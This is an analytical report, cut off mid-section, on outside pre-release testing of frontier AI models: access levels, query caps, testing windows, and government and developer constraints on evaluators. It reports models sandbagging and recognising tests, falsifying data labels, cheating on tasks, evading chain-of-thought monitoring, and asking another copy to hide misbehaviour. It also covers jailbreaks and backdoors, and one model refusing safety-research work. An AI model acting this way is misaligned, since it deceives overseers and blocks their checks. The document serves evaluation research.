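Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. None of the usual reasons fits well. Anthropic had time to let METR test the model, and the Financial Times, cited by Kelly, reports that it gave access to American organisations similar to UK AISI. The institute already had experience with Mythos 5. The institute's incident with that model had become public four weeks earlier, but no public evidence connects it to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

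A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

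Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but the order of events is less clear, because newspapers reported the missing access about two weeks before they reported the request. The request may still have come first and been reported later. The official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic's launch announcement said the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

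On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give Britain early access. Butcher attributes the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Press coverage at the time could give the impression that both companies had stopped sharing models altogether. The record for individual models is more mixed:

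| Model | Release, 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none, but neither company confirmed this |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Tested, possibly only after release |

Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that a company is firmly on record as withholding. UK AISI went without it for at least 40 days, from its launch until the reported reversal. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times reports when, or whether, the institute received it. The request was reported withdrawn only 17 days after it was first reported.

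A tester with access only to Fable 5.1, the version of the same model with stronger safeguards, could study those safeguards but would struggle to measure what the model could do in a cyberattack without them.

OpenAI's decision to let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra did not obviously conflict with the request, since American agencies may have seen that model first. The institute still published its findings about Astra on 28 September. By 1 December, it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. This suggests the request did no lasting damage to its work with OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models and leaves tests of other developers' models for the future, so it does not show whether access to Anthropic's models had recovered.

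The American government had a plausible reason to get access first. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in software, the government will want time to repair its own systems. But that is a better reason to delay a wide release than to keep the model from an allied testing institute, which is trying to find the same dangers.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If an American review took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and a British evaluation then took four weeks, the two would take 58 days, about as long as Anthropic usually went between Opus releases in 2026. A company in a hurry would probably launch without the British results. Letting both governments test at once would avoid the delay, and they could agree to keep particular vulnerabilities secret until somebody had fixed them. Outsiders can't tell whether the White House considered this. CBS News' *White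 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

The White House had made a request, which the companies could formally refuse. But in June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic had good reason to think the government could turn a request into an order. Complying was less clearly a free decision than leaving evaluators out to meet a launch date.

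## What evaluators can see and change

In 2026, several companies gave outside evaluators more access than customers get, but not access to the model's internals. OpenAI and Meta supplied versions that don't refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind switched off its filters. None of the three reported letting outsiders fine-tune a model freely or read the values it computes while running. With this access, an evaluator can show that a model can do something dangerous, but will struggle to show that it can't or won't.

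### One question at each depth of access

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a closed model could help someone fix a failed virology experiment. The laboratory has written 200 questions and knows the right answers.

With black-box access, the laboratory sends the questions and reads the replies. On the public product it gets 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 130 refusals. These results show roughly what a customer who asks plainly would get, but not how many of the refused questions the model could answer. If the company switches off the filters around the model, some of the refusals disappear, while others remain because the company trained the model to refuse. A helpful-only version, which lacks that training, answers nearly everything and gets 120 right, so the laboratory can conclude that the model can answer at least 60% of the questions correctly.

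The true figure may be higher, because a score also depends on the tools and computing power the evaluator provides. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which performance improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at the highest budget, and OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

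The laboratory can also ask to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the reasoning reaches the right answer but the reply gives a wrong one, the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. The laboratory can use these to tell a confident answer from a lucky guess. It may also be able to fine-tune the model on its own data. If a little training on virology textbooks raises the score from 120 to 170, the ability was easy to bring out, and anyone else who could fine-tune the model might do the same.

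White-box access exposes everything, including the weights, activations and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in one number would change the output. The laboratory can use gradients to calculate which wording would make a harmful answer more likely, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. It can also search the activations for signs that the model has detected a dangerous topic, even when its reply looks innocent.

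Evaluators need information from outside the model to answer some questions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to such information "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. If 80 of the 200 test questions are in the training data, the laboratory's score partly measures memory. If the company has already tested the model on laboratory protocols, the evaluators can spend their time on something else.

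Authors draw the lines between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and as white-box only if evaluators can also rewrite the formula that training optimises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes both custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models as "outside-the-box" access. Readers therefore learn little from a system card that mentions "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the evaluators could do.

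### Why prompts and replies may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit can't be rigorous if auditors see only inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They also can't study parts of the system separately. If a dangerous request fails, they may not know whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. If somebody stole the weights, only the model's own tendency to decline would remain.

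Black-box tests also do little to help developers fix a model. A developer can train the model on the failures the auditors found, but this may not fix the underlying cause. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

White-box methods find more faults, and different ones. People tend to write attacks in ordinary language, while gradient methods often produce apparent gibberish that works just as well and that no human tester would have thought of. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This somewhat weakens the case for white-box access, since evaluators can use an open model's gradients instead. But they can't count on an attack carrying over, and they learn little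 about the closed model's own weaknesses from one that fails.

Access to a model's internals matters most when auditors find no problem. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With prompts alone, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, she can train a classifier, a small program that sorts examples into groups, to tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's internal state. If the classifier can't, the model probably doesn't represent users' politics and so can't adjust its answers to them. This is better evidence, but the classifier may have been too weak to find the signal, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect.

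*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system would really behave. An auditor with the weights but no access to the running product could miss a fault in how the company had put the product together. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

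Evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened the argument for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which researchers found dangerous abilities by altering the model's internals, after prompting had missed them. As of January 2026, however, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for closed models is extrapolated from open ones. The people making the case also overlap. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which sells evaluations and wants more access for them, and Casper also co-wrote the Charnock paper.

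Black-box tests still produce useful findings. UK AISI watched what GPT-6 Astra did, read what it wrote, and found that it would sometimes attack simulated targets that were not part of its task. A well-designed scenario can reveal more than a poor test with full access to the model's weights.

### Three access levels and the word "appropriate"

Charnock and colleagues try to make the EU Code's requirement for "appropriate" access more concrete by assigning an access level (AL) to each of the three standards the word covers.

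| Level | Access to the model | Non-public information | Standard in the Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and how well they perform, basic statements about internal tests | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the filters | Also how the company ran its own tests, and the tools and settings it uses | State of the art | Large jumps in ability |
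| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, custom training formulas, direct access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More innovative | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

The information a company gives evaluators can vary in depth as much as the access it gives them to the model. At the low end, a company might answer yes or no when evaluators ask whether its own test results contradict theirs. OpenAI gave METR an assurance of this kind. If a company shared its sample sizes and methods, evaluators could judge how far to trust its results, and with complete transcripts they could look for mistakes. Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, an evaluator could read the entire training dataset and still miss a backdoor that would be easier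 to find in the model's activations.

They match the levels to legal standards based on their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They argue for AL1 partly on the grounds that companies already do much of it, which makes it best practice. But a standard that follows common practice will stay low if companies all offer little. They have a better argument for access to helpful-only models. The Code entitles evaluators to the least-safeguarded version after a model goes on sale, and giving it to them beforehand is probably no riskier.

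AL3 is harder to classify. The Code lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get where appropriate, so it is odd to treat them as an optional extra beyond the state of the art. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that activations are already part of the state of the art for tests of deception, and calls on the EU to state this in guidelines. If the EU agreed, companies would find it harder to defend deception tests that relied on prompts alone.

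The levels also don't match the Code's exceptions well. AL1 might suit minor updates, but the Code often doesn't require outside testing of these updates because they are comparably safe to an earlier model. The models that do need outside testing are more likely to be big advances, for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 or higher.

### What companies said they gave

For its summer index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name the deepest access any outside evaluator had before release. The survey offered five steps:

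1. the standard API with its normal filters
2. the API with safety filters disabled
3. a helpful-only or base model without filters
4. fine-tuning without safety restrictions
5. direct access to read and change activations or weights

No company chose step 4 or 5.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only or base model (step 3), with visible chain of thought for evaluators who need it | Above customers' quotas, but capped |
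| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safety filters disabled (step 2) | Above customers' quotas, but capped |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only or base model (step 3) | Above customers' quotas, but capped |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Survey question left blank; UK AISI had pre-release checkpoints and the full chain of thought | Not reported |

OpenAI and Meta thus provided the helpful-only model that AL1 calls for. Google DeepMind's answer describes a model without filters, which falls short of AL1 on that point because such a model can still refuse requests. Its evaluators could have underestimated Gemini's abilities if they mistook refusals for ignorance, though experienced testers know to look for this.

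Anthropic's entry is based on its system card, which reports that UK AISI tested Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment with and without reasoning. The entry has no mention of a helpful-only version. The access Anthropic gives may differ for other models, since UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

Non-public information can be as useful as another step on this ladder. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said this made the stress tests more rigorous and weaknesses easier to find. A tester who knows what a filter looks for can immediately try borderline cases that a determined attacker would need months of trial and error to find.

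Evaluators generally see the model and some documents, but not the company's day-to-day work, unless they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations haven't included access to a developer's live internal systems.

### How many tries a clean result takes

Query caps matter most when evaluators are looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1-(1-p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it, evaluators need ln(0.05)/ln(1-p) tries, which is very close to 3/p when p is small.

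| True rate of the behaviour | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 500 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 0.5% |

According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Apollo Research caught GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, an evaluator with 500 runs would have a 57% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance.

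The companies haven't given figures for their caps, but a hypothetical cap shows the effect. Suppose an evaluator may send 60 requests a minute, and the model needs 100 requests to finish one long task. Running day and night, the evaluator can complete 864 tasks a day. Looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 tasks takes three and a half days, and looking for one that occurs once in 100,000 takes almost a year. Evaluators usually want to try several scenarios, and each needs its own runs.

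By the same arithmetic, a clean result doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour. If 3,000 tries turn up nothing, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but it could still be 1 in 2,000. A model with that rate that carried out a million such tasks a day for customers would misbehave about 500 times a day. A company could tolerate 500 rude replies a day but not 500 attempts to break into other systems. A report of a clean test should therefore give the number of tries, so that readers can calculate the approximate upper limit on the rate, which is three divided by that number.

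Higher caps would help, but deeper access can reduce the number of tries needed. If the behaviour is a single word, such as "yes" in answer to a dangerous question, evaluators with access to log-probabilities can see in one query that the model gave that word a chance of 1 in 100,000. Estimating the chance is harder for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions, because no single word determines the outcome. With gradients, evaluators can search for the inputs that make a behaviour most likely instead of waiting for it to appear by chance.

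The formula also assumes that every try resembles real use and that the evaluator recognises the behaviour whenever it happens. Running one prompt 3,000 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but little information about others. And if the model can detect that it is being tested, the behaviour may occur at a different rate than in real use, however many tries the evaluator gets.

### Models that recognise a test

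Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A model might notice that a company's email system contains only six messages, all about a scandal, and behave unusually well. Apollo Research thinks this ability comes from general reasoning about circumstances, which is useful for many tasks, so it is likely to increase as models improve.

A model may write in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test. In one of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the model had reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove abilities or block the release. It still scored between 99.6% and 100%, so Apollo found little sign of sandbagging. But OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without that pressure. GPT-5.5 may not sandbag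 at all, or it may avoid sandbagging only when it suspects a test. Evaluators who couldn't read the chain of thought would have seen only the reassuring scores. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to this reasoning since GPT-5.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. Apollo Research did this with o3 in a joint project with OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being in a test, covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% of cases. When they inserted such passages into other samples, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning partway through, which standard black-box access doesn't allow.

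A model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview by comparing activations on contrasting sets of prompts and by using a tool that translates activations into words. It found unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in only 0.8%, so an outsider who had read all of the model's reasoning would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

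Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected. This does not show that the model evades monitoring on its own, but OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

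Apollo Research therefore makes three demands. Evaluators should get access to activations, along with the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress awareness in its own tests, evaluators should be able to use the same control. And outside evaluators should generally have the same kinds of access as internal ones, unless the company can show they don't need it.

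The demand for equal access is the easiest to defend, because the company has already judged that its own staff can't test the model properly without those tools. The case for access to activations is strong but less settled. Suppressing an internal pattern may affect more than the model's awareness of being tested, so extra misbehaviour afterwards could come partly from the disruption rather than from how the model usually behaves. The methods for reading activations can also miss things. But without activations, evaluators looking for deception have to rely on what the model writes, which a deceptive model could falsify.

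### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Companies worry that deeper access will expose their models to theft, but white-box methods can work without giving evaluators a copy of the weights. The simplest alternative is a research API like the one Shevlane proposed, which runs the evaluators' own programs on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if evaluators can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. They also describe a variant in which evaluators develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model.

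The difficulty is deciding which results may leave the server. A small sample of the weights is unlikely to endanger the company, but certain combinations of weights and activations may let somebody reconstruct parameters. A list of forbidden outputs has to cover such combinations, and a cautious company might forbid so much that the API becomes useless. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the company can object to a particular request and somebody rules on the objection. In 2024 they considered designing such an API an open research problem.

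Apollo's proposed control over evaluation awareness would avoid much of this difficulty. The AI company could add an API setting that suppresses the model's awareness of being evaluated, and evaluators would see only the changed replies. They would have to trust that the setting did what the company claimed, but it would reveal far less than access to the activations would.

Bucknall and colleagues considered using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, for the mutual privacy problem. An enclave protects both the test questions and the weights, while a research API on the company's own servers protects only the weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tools like enclaves probably had to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before companies could rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still required everyone involved to be online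 at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also list zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove it had run an agreed test correctly without revealing the model, though the proof wouldn't show whether the test was a good one.

Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the company, with full access to the model and no way to take anything out. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work to remote access but considered it unfeasible at the time. On-site work would suit interpretability research much better than an enclave that returns one agreed score, because each result in that research determines the next question.

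All of these arrangements also need ordinary controls, such as confidentiality agreements, logs and accounts that expire. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there are no standard procedures for withdrawing access, so evaluators may keep it indefinitely after they finish. A company that can't reliably end an evaluator's access has good reason to hesitate before sharing its model's activations.

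The technical obstacles apply mainly to AL3. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today, because companies can offer it through an API and manage the remaining risks with existing technical and legal safeguards. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API in 2023. Immature enclaves may explain why outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations, but not why no company in the 2026 survey reported letting an evaluator fine-tune one without restrictions.

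## How much time evaluators get

Deep access does little good if evaluators don't have time to use it. In the 2025 and 2026 cases with a disclosed duration, outside evaluators worked for between three days and about three weeks. The EU Code of Practice suggests at least four weeks. Evaluators whose tests are ready can learn something useful in a few days, but those who have to invent new tests usually can't. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 largely for this reason.

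### What has to fit into the window

Evaluators first have to connect their software to the model and adapt their tests. They then look for the tools and instructions that bring out its best performance, check odd results, write a report and usually wait for the company to review it. METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
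- **5 November:** METR got a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had suppressed any abilities.
- **7 November:** METR received a second checkpoint.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
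- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR thus had two days between the warning and the draft. It collected all its published results on the final checkpoint after the warning.

The tests measured the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's software could have used to save tokens, so METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. It also tried two other programs for running the model as an agent. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own, but it didn't manage a like-for-like comparison in time.

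Checking the results changed them considerably. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to almost 3 hours 30 minutes. These changes didn't affect METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk of the kinds it was studying, but similar changes could matter a lot for a model closer to a danger threshold.

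Cheating caused far more trouble in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A few more days for repeat runs would probably not have produced a robust estimate, because METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and those take much longer to write.

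Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using existing benchmarks and basic red teaming. These evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, build custom software or repeat failed runs. METR did repeat its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it already had a large set of tasks, and results from earlier models to compare with.

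Short windows also leave disproportionately little time for testing, because some steps take about the same time however long the window is. If connecting to the model and writing the report take a day each, an evaluator with three days has one day left for testing, while an evaluator with 20 days has 18.

### Disclosed windows and the 20-day guideline

The EU Code's guideline is that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, but the wording allows shorter tests. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, similarly describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so a small update might need less.

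miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public statements about testing windows. The compilation is mostly the work of an AI model, with spot checks and corrections by its author, so the entries in the table that rest on it alone are less certain. The fourth column counts weekdays, ignores public holidays and gives the result as a share of 20.

| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed window | Weekdays | Source |
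|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 (25%) | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 (55–75%) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 (75%) | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 (under 25%) | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 (45%) | METR |
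| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 (30%) | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 (15%) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 (25%) | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 (30%) | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 (15%) | OpenAI |

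The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Five of the ten testing windows lasted a working week or less, and none reached 20 business days. These ten may not be typical, because many companies and evaluators don't disclose how long a test took. Information is especially scarce for autumn 2026. For example, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives the date of its report on Claude Opus 5.5 but not the date testing began.

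A short window doesn't show that a company broke the Code. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out before the Code existed, and the guideline allows shorter windows for risks and methods that need less time. But most of these windows are so far below 20 days that unusually quick tests can't explain them all.

### GPT-5: four weeks of access, three weeks of work

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to the guideline. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore first had access 20 weekdays before release, but its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days.

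If the guideline's 20 days are for testing alone, METR had three quarters of the suggested time. If they also cover the company's response, METR had the full 20 days, provided its access lasted until release. OpenAI received the preliminary results on a Friday, which left three full working days before the Thursday launch. That is enough time to delay a launch or tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

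Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of past models and credited greater access and better methods. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives two examples: an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The longer window probably helped too, but it's unclear how much.

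### Opus 4.6: what three days can show

UK AISI had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, or 15% of the guideline. It looked at whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. Anthropic published the institute's findings in the system card:

- The model did not sabotage research in any of the tests.
- It refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
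- It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for those two models.
- Given one real and one simulated conversation, it picked out the simulation 80% of the time.

This is a lot to learn in three days, but the institute had tested earlier Claude models and could compare the new one with them. The finding on refusals is fairly convincing because the difference is large and refusals are easy to see.

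The absence of sabotage is weaker evidence. UK AISI pointed out that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident it wouldn't be caught. The evidence is weaker still because the model was better than its predecessors at recognising tests but mentioned them less often.

Evaluators need much less time to find a fault than to rule one out. UK AISI took six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. SecureBio had the same model for eight days, and three of its experts spent a combined 22 hours in conversation with it. They could sometimes weaken refusals by rewording a request. But SecureBio did not systematically test the model's resistance to jailbreaks, and remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards.

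### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo co-wrote and endorsed a summary in the system card with the caveat that the work should not be treated as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

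Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Even if Apollo kept its access until the day before, it had only eight weekdays from the second checkpoint, or 40% of the guideline. According to miclchen, Apollo indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

The evaluators had too little time, but a longer window might not have been enough. Apollo would also have needed tests that Opus 4.6 didn't recognise, or a way to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic, which was already using such a method on the model, thought that Opus 4.6 would have behaved substantially better than Opus 4.1 even if it had been much less aware of being tested. Apollo often saw the model mention a test, but UK AISI rarely did, so the problem also depended on the scenarios.

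Apollo, one of the best-known evaluators of deceptive behaviour, could not reach a conclusion about the model, and Anthropic released it less than two weeks after Apollo first saw it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, argues that the missing result should have caused alarm, and it is right about how serious the problem was. But its complaint that Anthropic buried the result as a procedural footnote is unfair, because Anthropic gave the result its own heading and quoted Apollo's explanation in full.

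Anyone counting outside evaluators from the headings of that system card would include Apollo. Apollo did receive access, but counting it as having assessed the model would be badly misleading. A better record would state how long each evaluator had, which version it tested, whether it finished and what it concluded. Apollo's entry for Opus 4.6 would show two checkpoints and no conclusion. METR's entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would show a finished evaluation that produced a judgement about risk but no reliable measurement of the model's time horizon.

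### Early checkpoint or final model

Evaluators can start sooner if they accept an unfinished model, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the results no longer apply. Evaluators who wait for the final version avoid this problem but may have only a few days to test it.

Evaluators who test an early version can also misjudge a model's dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, some did better on questions about weapons, while others did better on cybersecurity or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot. An outsider who receives only one snapshot can't do this, and that snapshot may be weak in the field being tested.

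Evaluators can reduce the problem by checking the final model afterwards. UK AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the released version. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model and report any differences. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a "representative launch candidate".

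Safeguards are particularly likely to change late, because developers fix them in response to the tests. After UK AISI found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates. OpenAI reports that the final version of the cyber safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had found. But UK AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Evaluators therefore need time to test the fix after they report a fault.

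### Before or after staff use the model

According to the Future of Life Institute's summer index, outside testing ended after broad internal deployment for GPT-5.5 and before it for Muse Spark. Companies can define "broad" differently, so the two answers aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's system card confirms that its staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, since some of its tests drew on records of that use.

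For some risks, it matters little whether outsiders evaluate a model before or after the developer deploys it internally. If the danger is that a customer will get help with a biological weapon, the evaluation only has to finish before release. But a model could also sabotage the developer's research or speed up the creation of more dangerous models before it is released. To prevent those harms, outsiders have to evaluate the model before wide internal use.

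METR partly allowed for this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It assumed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in internal use 60 days before the release, and shifted its forecast accordingly. METR had previously estimated that time horizons double every four to seven months. At those rates, a 60-day lead would mean a time horizon roughly 22% to 41% longer. METR chose the 60-day figure before it had any information from OpenAI. OpenAI later gave it confidential details that made it more confident in its final upper limit.

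Testing a model after internal use has begun also lets evaluators learn from what has gone wrong. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, but warned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring. It said outsiders could not check for this in an ordinary test before release, however long, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

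Some slower outside reviews can wait until after a model's release. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's launch. That was too late to affect the release, but Anthropic could still use the review to decide how to monitor the model or what to change before the next one.

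## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

Evaluators with deep access and plenty of time may still depend on the company they are testing. In two well-documented arrangements from autumn 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, the company chose the evaluator, covered its computing costs and could remove confidential material from the report. But the company paid no fee, and the evaluator kept control of its conclusions.

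### How dependence can bend a finding

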